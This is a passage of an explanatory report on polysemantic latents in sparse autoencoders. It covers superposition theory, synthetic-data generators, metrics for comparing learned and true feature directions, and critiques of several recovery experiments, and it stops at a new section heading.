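# Polysemantic latents in sparse autoencoders: what experiments on synthetic data with known features show

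## What are superposition, polysemanticity and sparse autoencoders?

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces an activation of 512 numbers, one from each neuron. Trained networks would be much easier to explain from their inner workings if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing in the input. Some neurons, called monosemantic, do this, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

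A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much simpler network that researchers train on another network's activations, hoping that its hidden units, called latents, will be less polysemantic than the original network's neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method back to decades of work on sparse coding and say it reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. But latents can be polysemantic too, and this is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of what the model represents.

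### Features as directions

In this report, a feature is one of the underlying variables that generate an activation, such as whether the text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. The term is hard to define for trained networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They leaned towards the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Synthetic data avoids this difficulty because the experimenter decides what the features are.

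The usual assumption about how features make up an activation is that they add. Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in the space of activations and a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

or h = Wf for short, where the matrix W has the directions as its columns. A text in French that also mentions a dog would give some amount of the French direction plus some amount of the dog direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns only the step from features to activation; the features themselves may depend on the input in very complicated ways.

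A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features as directions in that space, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap at least one other (their directions have a non-zero inner product), and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's strength from the activation to within a small error. Without the second condition, the definition would include sets of overlapping features that no decoder could recover.

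*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. Red, green and blue are represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with only one third of full red, is at the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue is at the same point, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel and leave one third of red. If at most two colours can be present at once, each point identifies one mixture. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features if all three are rarely present together.

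### The toy model of 2022

Whether a network would learn such an arrangement by ordinary training was an open question until Elhage and colleagues built a small model to find out. An input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each one is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to d numbers, with d smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

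h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training changes W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance weight. The set-up does not require superposition. After training, the columns of W show which features have a direction and how those directions are arranged.

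Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Without the ReLU, the best solution never stores more features than there are dimensions, because the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, negative interference on an absent feature adds no error, because the output becomes zero, which is the correct value. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, but it also weakens the real signal.

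The smallest case fits on the back of an envelope. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two on/off features, each present independently with probability p, and a single dimension to hold them. One option is to store the first and always report the second as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other is to store them as +1 and −1. The ReLU decoder then reads both correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and it misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing wins when p is below one half. (If the first option reports the dropped feature at its average value instead of zero, its error is p(1 − p) and the break-even point moves to one third.)

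Elhage and colleagues found that a network with five features of varying importance and two dimensions represented the features differently at different levels of sparsity (S). At S = 0, where every feature is always present, the two most important features take perpendicular directions and the other three are not represented. At S = 0.8, the four most important features form two antipodal (exactly opposite) pairs, and the fifth is still not represented. At S = 0.9, all five features are represented as the corners of a pentagon, and positive interference appears for the first time. Suppose all five directions have length one and only the first feature is present, at full strength. The outputs before bias and ReLU are then 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative outputs, but the bias has to offset the neighbours'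 positive ones.

To say how much room a feature has, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair 1/2 and a corner of the pentagon 2/5. In a larger run with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average stuck at 1 and at 1/2 over wide ranges of S, and individual features clustered at a handful of such fractions. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that this tidy geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

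The basic effect replicates. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, retrained the model with 20 dimensions and equal importance, three times per setting. With 40 features, the share scored as having a dimension of its own was 100 per cent at S = 0, 26 per cent at 0.3, 2 per cent at 0.6 and zero from 0.8 upwards. The 100 per cent cannot be literally true, because 20 dimensions can hold only 20 perpendicular directions; Bal notes that a feature whose vector has shrunk almost to zero also scores 1. The control with 20 features showed no superposition at any sparsity once it was trained for long enough. A shorter first run at S = 0.99 had seemed to put 82 per cent of the features in superposition. Rare features give the network few examples to learn from, so an undertrained network can appear to use superposition.

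*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much superposition can reduce the loss. Its model keeps the shared W but has no bias, lets strengths take either sign, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, φ(t) = tᵐ. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. Compared with a network that always outputs zero, the best W without superposition lowers the loss by an amount of order p·d. With superposition and more than dᵐ features, the best reduction lies between min(p·dᵐ, d·p^(1/m)) and min(p·dᵐ, d), up to constants and for well-behaved distributions of strength. When p is below roughly d^(−m), both bounds equal p·dᵐ. For example, with m = 3, d = 10 and features present on fewer than one input in a thousand, the reduction is on the order of 1,000p with superposition and 10p without it. For denser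 features the bounds differ, but even the lower one exceeds p·d when p is small. With m = 1 the network is linear and superposition gives no advantage, as in the linear version of the 2022 model.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead study when the features can be recovered, using on/off features and the original ReLU decoder. If the feature directions are suitably spread out, the decoder identifies exactly which features are present, with high probability, as long as the average number present is at most of order d/log n. If the decoder must succeed on every possible combination of features, the limit drops to order √d.

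The basic toy model and the theorems about random inputs treat features as independent. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on which words occur together in passages of WikiText-103, a text collection, and found that when features are correlated, interference can help reconstruction as well as add noise that the decoder must filter out. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the trained network represents them so that the presence of one adds to the reconstruction of the other.

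### Directions and units

Superposition concerns the directions that represent features, while polysemanticity concerns how individual units respond, so units can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with a rotation. If two features are stored along the axes of two neurons, each neuron tracks one feature. If both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the directions remain perpendicular, and the activation holds the same information as before.

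Superposition can also exist in spaces without neurons, such as a word embedding or the residual stream of a transformer (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). No axis is special in these spaces, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate responds to, but one can still ask whether the space has more feature directions than dimensions.

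Polysemantic neurons can achieve a lower loss even in a network with no superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the lowest possible prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The 2024 post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. The natural method combines functions of x + y and x − y, so every neuron responds to both inputs even though there are only two things to represent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes of polysemanticity,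 including accidents of random initialisation.

Superposition does imply polysemanticity, though not the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one of them. A rotation is enough to fix the 45-degree case, but it cannot give each of n features its own axis when there are only d < n axes. A method for undoing superposition therefore needs more units than the layer has dimensions.

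### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE does this by running the toy model's shape the other way round. The toy network squeezes many features into a few dimensions and expands them again. An SAE starts from the few dimensions, expands them into a larger number of latents, and then returns to the activation. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly rearranged, an activation x gives latent activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

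f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

A latent's encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when it fires and how strongly. Its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the reconstruction. A tied SAE forces the two directions to be the same. In an untied SAE they can differ, so a latent may fire on one feature and add a different one to the reconstruction, and either direction can be polysemantic. The decoder directions together form the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer with 512 neurons.

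Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·P(f),

where P is a penalty on codes that use many latents and λ sets its weight. Some designs also add an auxiliary term. The first part rewards faithful reconstruction. The average number of latents that fire per input is the L0, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep it low:

- An L1 SAE uses a ReLU for σ and the sum of the latent activations for P, so that every bit of activity has a cost.
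- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each input, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the k × B largest activations across a whole batch of B inputs, so that some inputs can use more than k latents and others fewer; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and penalises the number of latents that fire.

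The L1 penalty is known to push correct activations down along with spurious ones, because it grows with activation. When Bal kept the same latents active and refitted only their strengths, activations rose by 22.5 per cent in an L1 SAE and by almost nothing in a TopK SAE. TopK SAEs can have a different problem, dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an auxiliary loss removes almost all of them by the end of training.

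### Two meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" has now appeared in two senses. Feature sparsity is how rarely the true features occur in the data, while code sparsity is how few latents the SAE may use on each input. Suppose an experimenter makes data from 100 features, each present with probability 0.03. Then S is 0.97, and each input contains three features on average, so the true L0 is 3. If the experimenter trains TopK SAEs on these data with k = 1, k = 3 and k = 10, the code becomes less sparse as k increases, but feature sparsity stays the same.

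Even k = 3 is right only on average. In this example, about 23 per cent of inputs contain exactly three features, and the others contain more or fewer. This variation is the reason to use BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues found used a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others on the language model GPT-2 Small. For a real language model, though, nobody knows the true L0, so whoever trains the SAE has to guess k or λ.

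### Why the features must be known in advance

A low loss does not show that an SAE has found the right directions. For example, an SAE on a d-dimensional layer could have 2d latents, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each neuron. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but its latents would be as polysemantic as the neurons. Requiring a sparse code rules out this solution, but other wrong dictionaries can still score well on both reconstruction and sparsity. In their account of identifiability, Shi and colleagues describe measuring how strongly known directions are active and discovering unknown directions as separate problems.

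Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of how well an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They tried the total information in the code and the data, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on several signals, including reading what the latents fired on, how often they fired, and the reconstruction error. They also used toy models with known features, which they describe as crucial to their early progress. Measures computed from the true directions, such as the dimensionality above, also require known features, since nobody can write down W for a language model.

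An experimenter who generates activations from a chosen W can compare each decoder direction directly with the columns of W. This shows whether the direction lies along one column and, if not, which columns it mixes and by how much.

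## How is a synthetic test built, and how is mixing measured?

Most synthetic tests generate every activation from the same formula:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N.

This is the linear representation hypothesis again, where dᵢ is a feature's direction (here of length one) and cᵢ is its strength. Some versions add a constant offset. The experimenter draws the directions once, draws new strengths for each input, and trains the SAE on x alone.

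### The settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a generator that includes nearly every setting other researchers vary. The most basic settings are the number of features N and the dimension D, which together determine how much the feature directions overlap. If N is no larger than D, the experimenter can rule out superposition by making the directions perpendicular. If N is larger, most experimenters draw the directions at random. Two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√D, but a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour is much larger when there are many features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure overlap by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature.

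*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) puts 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The typical cosine between two features is 0.1, but the distribution of cosines between random directions implies that a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. Four times as many dimensions would halve this, while a hundred times as many features would raise it only to about 0.45.

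Each feature also has a firing probability pᵢ, and the sum of these probabilities is the true L0. In one data set, Korznikov and colleagues gave all 3,200 features a probability of 0.00625, so 20 were present on average. In another, they kept the average near 20 but varied the probabilities from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, because features in language models seem to vary this widely. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a power law with an adjustable exponent. Setting it to zero makes all features equally frequent, and raising it makes most of them rare.

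Each time a feature fires, the test draws its strength from a distribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, while Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues use log-normal distributions. The spread matters because an encoder can't always distinguish a weak firing from interference caused by a strong, overlapping feature.

### Correlation and hierarchy

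In real data many features occur together more often than chance would predict. To imitate this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first draw one normally distributed (Gaussian) number gᵢ per feature, with chosen correlations between these numbers. Feature i is present when

gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so this threshold gives feature i the intended firing probability whatever the correlations are. If two features are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, both thresholds are about 1.28. When their Gaussians are independent, the second feature is present on 10 per cent of the inputs that contain the first. This rises to about 32 per cent if the Gaussians have a correlation of 0.5, and falls below 1 per cent if the correlation is −0.5. The on/off firings are more weakly correlated than the Gaussians. A correlation of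 0.5 between the Gaussians gives a correlation of about 0.25 between the firings.

Sampling from a full table of correlations would be slow with thousands of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute each feature's Gaussian value from a small set of shared random numbers plus its own noise.

In 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture also started from correlated Gaussians, but they converted each one to a number between 0 and 1, scaled it down more for features later in the list, and used the result as the probability in a separate coin flip. The coin flips weaken the correlation. Without the scaling by position, if two features have a Gaussian correlation of 0.5 and each is present on 10 per cent of inputs, the presence of one raises the chance of the other only to about 12 per cent. Two experiments with "correlated features" can therefore differ greatly in how often those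 features occur together.

A hierarchy is a more extreme dependence, in which a specific feature (the child, such as "golden retriever") can be present only if a general one (the parent, such as "dog") is. The generator first draws all the features, then sets a child's strength to zero wherever its parent is absent. It can also allow at most one child per parent at a time and make a child stronger when its parent is strong. Removing children makes them rarer than intended, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise their probabilities beforehand. If a parent is present on 20 per cent of inputs and its only child should be present on 5 per cent, the generator draws the child with probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

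### Generated data and trained networks

An experimenter can also train a small network, such as the 2022 toy model, and use its compressed activations as the data. The experimenter still chooses the feature strengths, but training determines the directions. Bal trained a network to compress 32 features of decreasing importance into 8 dimensions. The network kept the 22 most important features and shrank the directions of the other 10 almost to zero. No SAE can recover a feature that is missing from the activations, so the score has to leave those 10 out.

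Trained networks can produce arrangements that random directions almost never do, such as the antipodal pairs described earlier. The 100-dimensional data above would contain no such pairs, since even the nearest neighbours have a cosine of only about 0.36. But generated data let the experimenter change one setting at a time, and they make the linear representation hypothesis true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat such data as a minimum test, because an SAE design that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

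### Comparing directions

Suppose three features have perpendicular directions and an SAE has learned three latents. The table gives the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and each feature's direction.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Latent A is clean, latent B mixes two features, and latent C points exactly away from feature 3.

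The oldest of the common scores is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture used in 2022. For each true feature it takes the highest cosine with any latent, and then averages over features:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. In the table the three maxima are 1.0, 0.8 and 0, so the MMCS is 0.6. It ignores surplus latents, and it lets several features claim the same latent.

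The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this sharing. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs. Despite the name, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's version it is an average of absolute cosines. The table's MCC is (1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.93, because the absolute value turns latent C into a perfect match. (Choi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for something else, the correlation between the activations of matched latents and the strengths of their features.)

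Latent uniqueness is the number of distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It falls when several latents duplicate one feature. In the table it is 1, the highest possible value, even though only latent A is right.

Many experimenters also count a feature as recovered if its best cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8 (Korznikov and colleagues) or 0.9 (Bal). These counts can differ sharply from reconstruction scores. When all features were equally common, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 features passed the 0.8 threshold.

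A given cosine is weaker evidence of a match in low dimensions, where random directions align more closely by chance. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 random latents would have an MMCS of roughly one third. In 8 dimensions, the closest of 128 random latents to any given feature would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.83 with it, not far below Bal's threshold.

A heat map shows the whole table of cosines as a grid of colours, with latents as rows and true features as columns. Researchers usually draw one for the encoder directions and one for the decoder directions, and sort the rows so that a clean SAE appears as a bright diagonal. In the decoder map:

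- a row with two bright cells is a latent that writes two features;
- a column with no bright cell is a feature that the SAE has missed;
- a column with several bright cells is a feature that several latents share.

In the encoder map, a positive cell means that the feature pushes the latent towards firing, and a negative cell means that the feature pushes it away from firing. In an untied SAE, the encoder and decoder maps can differ in the same row.

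If the true directions overlap, faint cells off the diagonal don't necessarily show mixing. A perfect decoder direction for feature 1 has the same cosines with the other features as d₁ does, so the right comparison is with a heat map of the true directions against one another. A cell of 0.31 is clear evidence of mixing if the features are perpendicular, but in Korznikov and colleagues' data it could be ordinary overlap.

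### Comparing firing

To measure when a latent fires, experimenters treat it as a detector for its matched feature, and count it as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. Accuracy is 99.3 per cent despite the 60 false positives, so it is a poor measure for rare features.

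Direction and firing scores often diverge. Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity of its matched directions averaged 0.983, but the correlation between activations and true strengths was only 0.833. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared 35 SAEs of five designs, trained at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily in four of the designs, while MCC levelled off or rose slightly. Extra firings lower precision without necessarily turning the decoder directions away from the features.

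Some scores examine only half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. A standard benchmark, which trains a small classifier on a few latents, gave 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after, because it never uses the decoder. Decoder scores ignore the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared the decoder directions of an SAE on the language model Pythia-160M at successive points in training, and found that they matched from one point to the next with cosines of 0.984 or more. It argues that such matches stay near 1 even when the latents' firing patterns are unrelated. Even the random starting directions matched the final ones with a cosine of 0.895.

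### A mixed latent with a good score

Take two perpendicular features and a latent with decoder direction

w = 0.95d₁ + 0.31d₂.

The latent's length is almost exactly one, so its cosine with feature 1 is 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Yet for each unit of feature 1 it adds, it also adds about a third of a unit of feature 2. A latent exactly at the threshold could contain even more of feature 2, up to 0.44 for every 0.9 of feature 1.

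Whether the mixture also affects when the latent fires depends on the encoder. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present and occurs independently on 5 per cent of inputs. If the encoder uses the same direction w with no bias, feature 2 alone gives the latent an activation of 0.31, so the latent fires when either feature is present. Its recall for feature 1 is perfect, but its precision is only about 0.51. With a bias of −0.35, feature 2 alone no longer makes it fire, and both precision and recall become 1. Despite a cosine of 0.95 and a perfect F1, the latent's output is still polysemantic, because it adds the same proportion of feature 2 to the reconstruction as before.

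The cosine alone does not show this, because a latent with 0.95 of feature 1 and about 0.03 of each of a hundred other features would also score 0.95. The latent's row of the heat map distinguishes that diffuse noise from a systematic mixture with 0.31 of a single other feature.

### The audit of July 2026

Bal tested whether a latent that closely matches a feature's direction also has the expected effect on that feature's output. The activations came from the trained network with 22 surviving features in 8 dimensions. Bal audited two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, one with k = 4 that recovered every feature by direction and one with k = 13 that Bal chose because it was poor. For each feature, Bal picked the latent with the highest absolute cosine and presented inputs that contained only that feature. Bal then set the latent to zero, decoded the result, passed it through the toy network's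 output stage, and compared the drop in the feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. In a reverse test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

In the k = 4 SAE, removing a feature's matched latent typically changed that feature about 169 times as much as it changed the others. But for 2 of the 22 features, removing the latent changed nothing because it did not fire on any of 500 inputs containing the feature, even though its cosine with the feature was above 0.9999. In the k = 13 SAE, removal had no effect for 17 of the 22 features, for the same reason.

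Those 17 are 77 per cent of all 22 matched pairs, including pairs below the 0.9 threshold, but Bal's abstract describes them as 77 per cent of the features that passed it. Over three training runs, only 11 per cent of features passed at k = 13 on average, which is two or three of the 22, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The 11 per cent is no better than chance, because 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would also pass the threshold for about 11 per cent of features. Many of the 17 were probably not recovered in any useful sense, so it is unsurprising that their latents had no effect.

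A second run, with random numbers and the order of computation fixed, gives a fairer count. At k = 4, all 22 features passed, but 2 of their latents never fired. At k = 13, 18 features passed, but 3 of their latents, with cosines of 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995, never fired. The jump from two or three recovered features to 18 shows how unstable the k = 13 setting is. Bal trained only one SAE per setting in this run.

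All five failures in the second run come from antipodal pairs. Features 1 and 8, for example, have directions with a cosine of −0.9998. In the k = 4 SAE, the same latent is the best match for both. It points along feature 1 and fires every time that feature is present. Feature 8 makes the latent's input negative, and the encoder passes only positive values, so the latent does not fire. An absolute cosine does not distinguish these cases, as with latent C in the table. Better training does not help, because a latent that fits feature 1 more closely also points more directly away from feature 8.

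For the k = 13 SAE in the first run, Bal's main explanation is instead that TopK kept selecting other latents over the matched ones. In the second run, one such matched latent was so close to the cut-off that it fired on one operating system but not on another.

The reverse test worked on all five antipodal features. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the others' did. But the encoder cannot produce negative activations, so this shows only that the decoder direction lies on the same line as the feature's direction.

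Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent per antipodal pair and that the opposite feature cannot be monitored. The evidence is incomplete because the audit reports only the best match for each feature by absolute cosine. The SAE has 128 latents for 22 features, so another latent could point along feature 8 almost as exactly and fire for it correctly without being reported. Keeping the sign of the cosine or checking every latent's recall for feature 8 would settle this.

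## When does a sparse autoencoder recover the true features?

In 2022 it was unclear whether an SAE would recover the true features, even from data built to suit it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, thought it might well learn a dictionary that reconstructed the activations but did not match the true features. To their slight surprise, the dictionary did match them. Many later tests are variations on their experiment.

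### The 2022 experiment

The synthetic data had 512 feature directions, drawn at random in 256 dimensions. Each activation contained about five features on average, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were much more frequent than others, and the correlated coin flips described earlier made some pairs occur together slightly more often than by chance. The SAE had a ReLU encoder, decoder directions of length one and an L1 penalty.

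With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the features well at penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. At lower penalties, too many latents fired, and the SAE could reconstruct the activations well without recovering the features. At higher penalties, too few fired. Recovery was also almost complete at widths from one to eight times the true number of features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the width grew.

Wider SAEs needed larger penalty coefficients, probably because the team divided the L1 term by the number of latents. Doubling the width therefore halved the L1 term for the same activations, and the coefficient had to double to compensate. The team compared widths at a coefficient of 0.1, which at eight times the true width is only as strong as 0.0125 at the true width. That is below the good range of 0.03 to 0.3 and may explain the slow decline. Sharkey called the division "pretty silly" in a later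 comment on Conjecture's report. Most SAEs use the plain sum of activations, so neither that range nor the need for a larger coefficient in wider SAEs necessarily applies to them.

The team also tried adding noise to the inputs and training the SAE to remove it. This recovered the features too, but the workable range of noise was narrower than the range of penalties, and MMCS was usually slightly lower.

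The original code was proprietary, but in 2023 *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the synthetic part with open code. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Commenters on the original report had objected that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised it to eight in *Minor sparse coding update* and made the feature frequencies follow a power law.

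### Choosing the settings without the answer

Identifying the good range of penalties directly requires knowing the true features, so the Conjecture team looked for signs of good settings that they could also measure on a language model.

Dead latents were one sign that the SAE's width or penalty was too large. They became common in those cases, but almost none appeared as long as the SAE had no more latents than there were true features. The SAE with the largest width and penalty that still had no dead latents was among those with the best recovery. This sign is less useful for newer SAEs, because an auxiliary loss can remove dead latents at any width.

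They also looked at how the two parts of the loss changed as the L1 penalty coefficient rose. The reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over a range, then jumped. The L1 term also stayed flat over a range, then dropped to zero. MMCS was high where the two flat ranges overlapped. The team combined the two curves into one score but soon stopped using it. According to *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, this score was the worst of their checks at distinguishing full from partial recovery.

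The third check measured the MMCS between each dictionary and all the wider ones. Two SAEs that have both found the true features must agree, while two that have failed will probably have failed in different ways. A dictionary that is too small should agree poorly with the others because it has to combine features. If both dictionaries are too large, their surplus latents should lower the agreement because there are no true features left for them to match. In the synthetic data, agreement peaked near the right width and penalty. However, a small dictionary could also learn just the most common features, one per latent. It would then agree perfectly with every wider dictionary, and the check would not reveal that it was too small.

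None of the three checks gave a clear result on a small language model. The team later suspected that they had severely undertrained those SAEs, and a second attempt on a much smaller model produced plots closer to those from the synthetic data.

### How far to trust agreement

Later researchers kept the third check, agreement between SAEs, and tested it against known features. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of tied TopK SAEs on 512 features in 256 dimensions. They measured each latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE and to its closest true feature. The correlation between these two similarities was 0.625, so agreement is informative but far from conclusive evidence that a latent matches a true feature. The main exception was a cluster of rarely firing latents, about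 15 per SAE in some runs and about 5 in others, that closely matched across the two SAEs but resembled no true feature.

Marks and colleagues then used agreement between SAEs as a training signal. They restarted any SAE that had too many inactive latents early in training, and added a penalty of α(1 − MMCS) between the dictionaries of SAEs trained side by side. The resulting SAEs recovered more of the true features, and the false cluster disappeared. However, agreement between SAEs trained to agree is no longer independent evidence that they are right. Their formulas also put three features in each input, but in the text they give the number as 36, the same as the k they used.

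Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their synthetic data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with at most three present at once, and their SAEs had 16 latents. A TopK SAE with the correct k reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true dictionary, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. For both types of SAE, agreement between five runs followed the same trend during training as the match to the true dictionary, and ended at a similar value.

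The TopK result is good evidence for the check, but the standard SAE's result is weaker evidence. Sixteen random directions in 8 dimensions would have an MCC of roughly 0.6 with the true features, and also with another random set. The standard SAE's two scores could be similar simply because both were near chance. Song and colleagues also drew the feature strengths from a normal distribution, which makes about half of them negative. A ReLU latent cannot output a negative number, which may explain some of the gap between the two designs.

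Agreement between runs is best at exposing errors that depend on the random start. If a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, every run may find that same wrong dictionary, and agreement will then be high.

### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many codes f satisfy x = Df, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Requiring f to be sparse can narrow these to a single code, as in the earlier example of three colours in a plane.

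Suppose two different codes, each with at most k features, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. So if no set of 2k directions can cancel this way, the code is unique.

How many directions it takes to cancel depends on how much they overlap. Let m be the largest absolute cosine between any two feature directions, and suppose that p of them cancel:

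c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_p d_p = 0,

with c₁ the largest coefficient in size. Taking the inner product of both sides with d₁ shows that the other p − 1 terms must together offset c₁. Each of them can contribute at most m|c₁|, so (p − 1)m must be at least 1, and p at least 1 + 1/m. Two codes of k features can therefore coincide only if 2k ≥ 1 + 1/m. Turned round, a code is unique if the number of features in it is

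k < (1 + 1/m)/2.

This condition is due to David Donoho and Michael Elad. If m = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so any code with up to five features is unique. Under the same condition, this code also has the smallest L1 norm of all the codes that produce x, according to the theorem as stated in *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (Weaver and Saito, 2019). It can therefore be found by minimising the L1 norm, which is efficient, while searching for the code with the fewest features is in general intractable.

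The guarantee is very conservative because it depends on the most overlapping pair of features and must hold for every possible combination. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the most overlapping pair has a cosine of about 0.28, so the condition guarantees a unique code only up to two active features. Conjecture's data had about five per input, and the SAE still recovered the dictionary. Weaver and Saito describe such bounds as fairly loose. For random directions, any 256 are linearly independent with probability one, so the sparsest code is unique up to 128 active features, though finding it could take impossibly long.

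Weaver and Saito cite a result for random dictionaries that is a more realistic guide to efficient recovery. L1 minimisation finds the right code with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times k·log(N/k), where N is the number of features and k is the number present at a time. Without the constant, k·log(N/k) is about 23 for Conjecture's data, which had 256 dimensions. It is about 101 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 features, 20 present at a time, in only 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues' test is therefore much harder, even with the true dictionary already known.

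### Learning the dictionary as well

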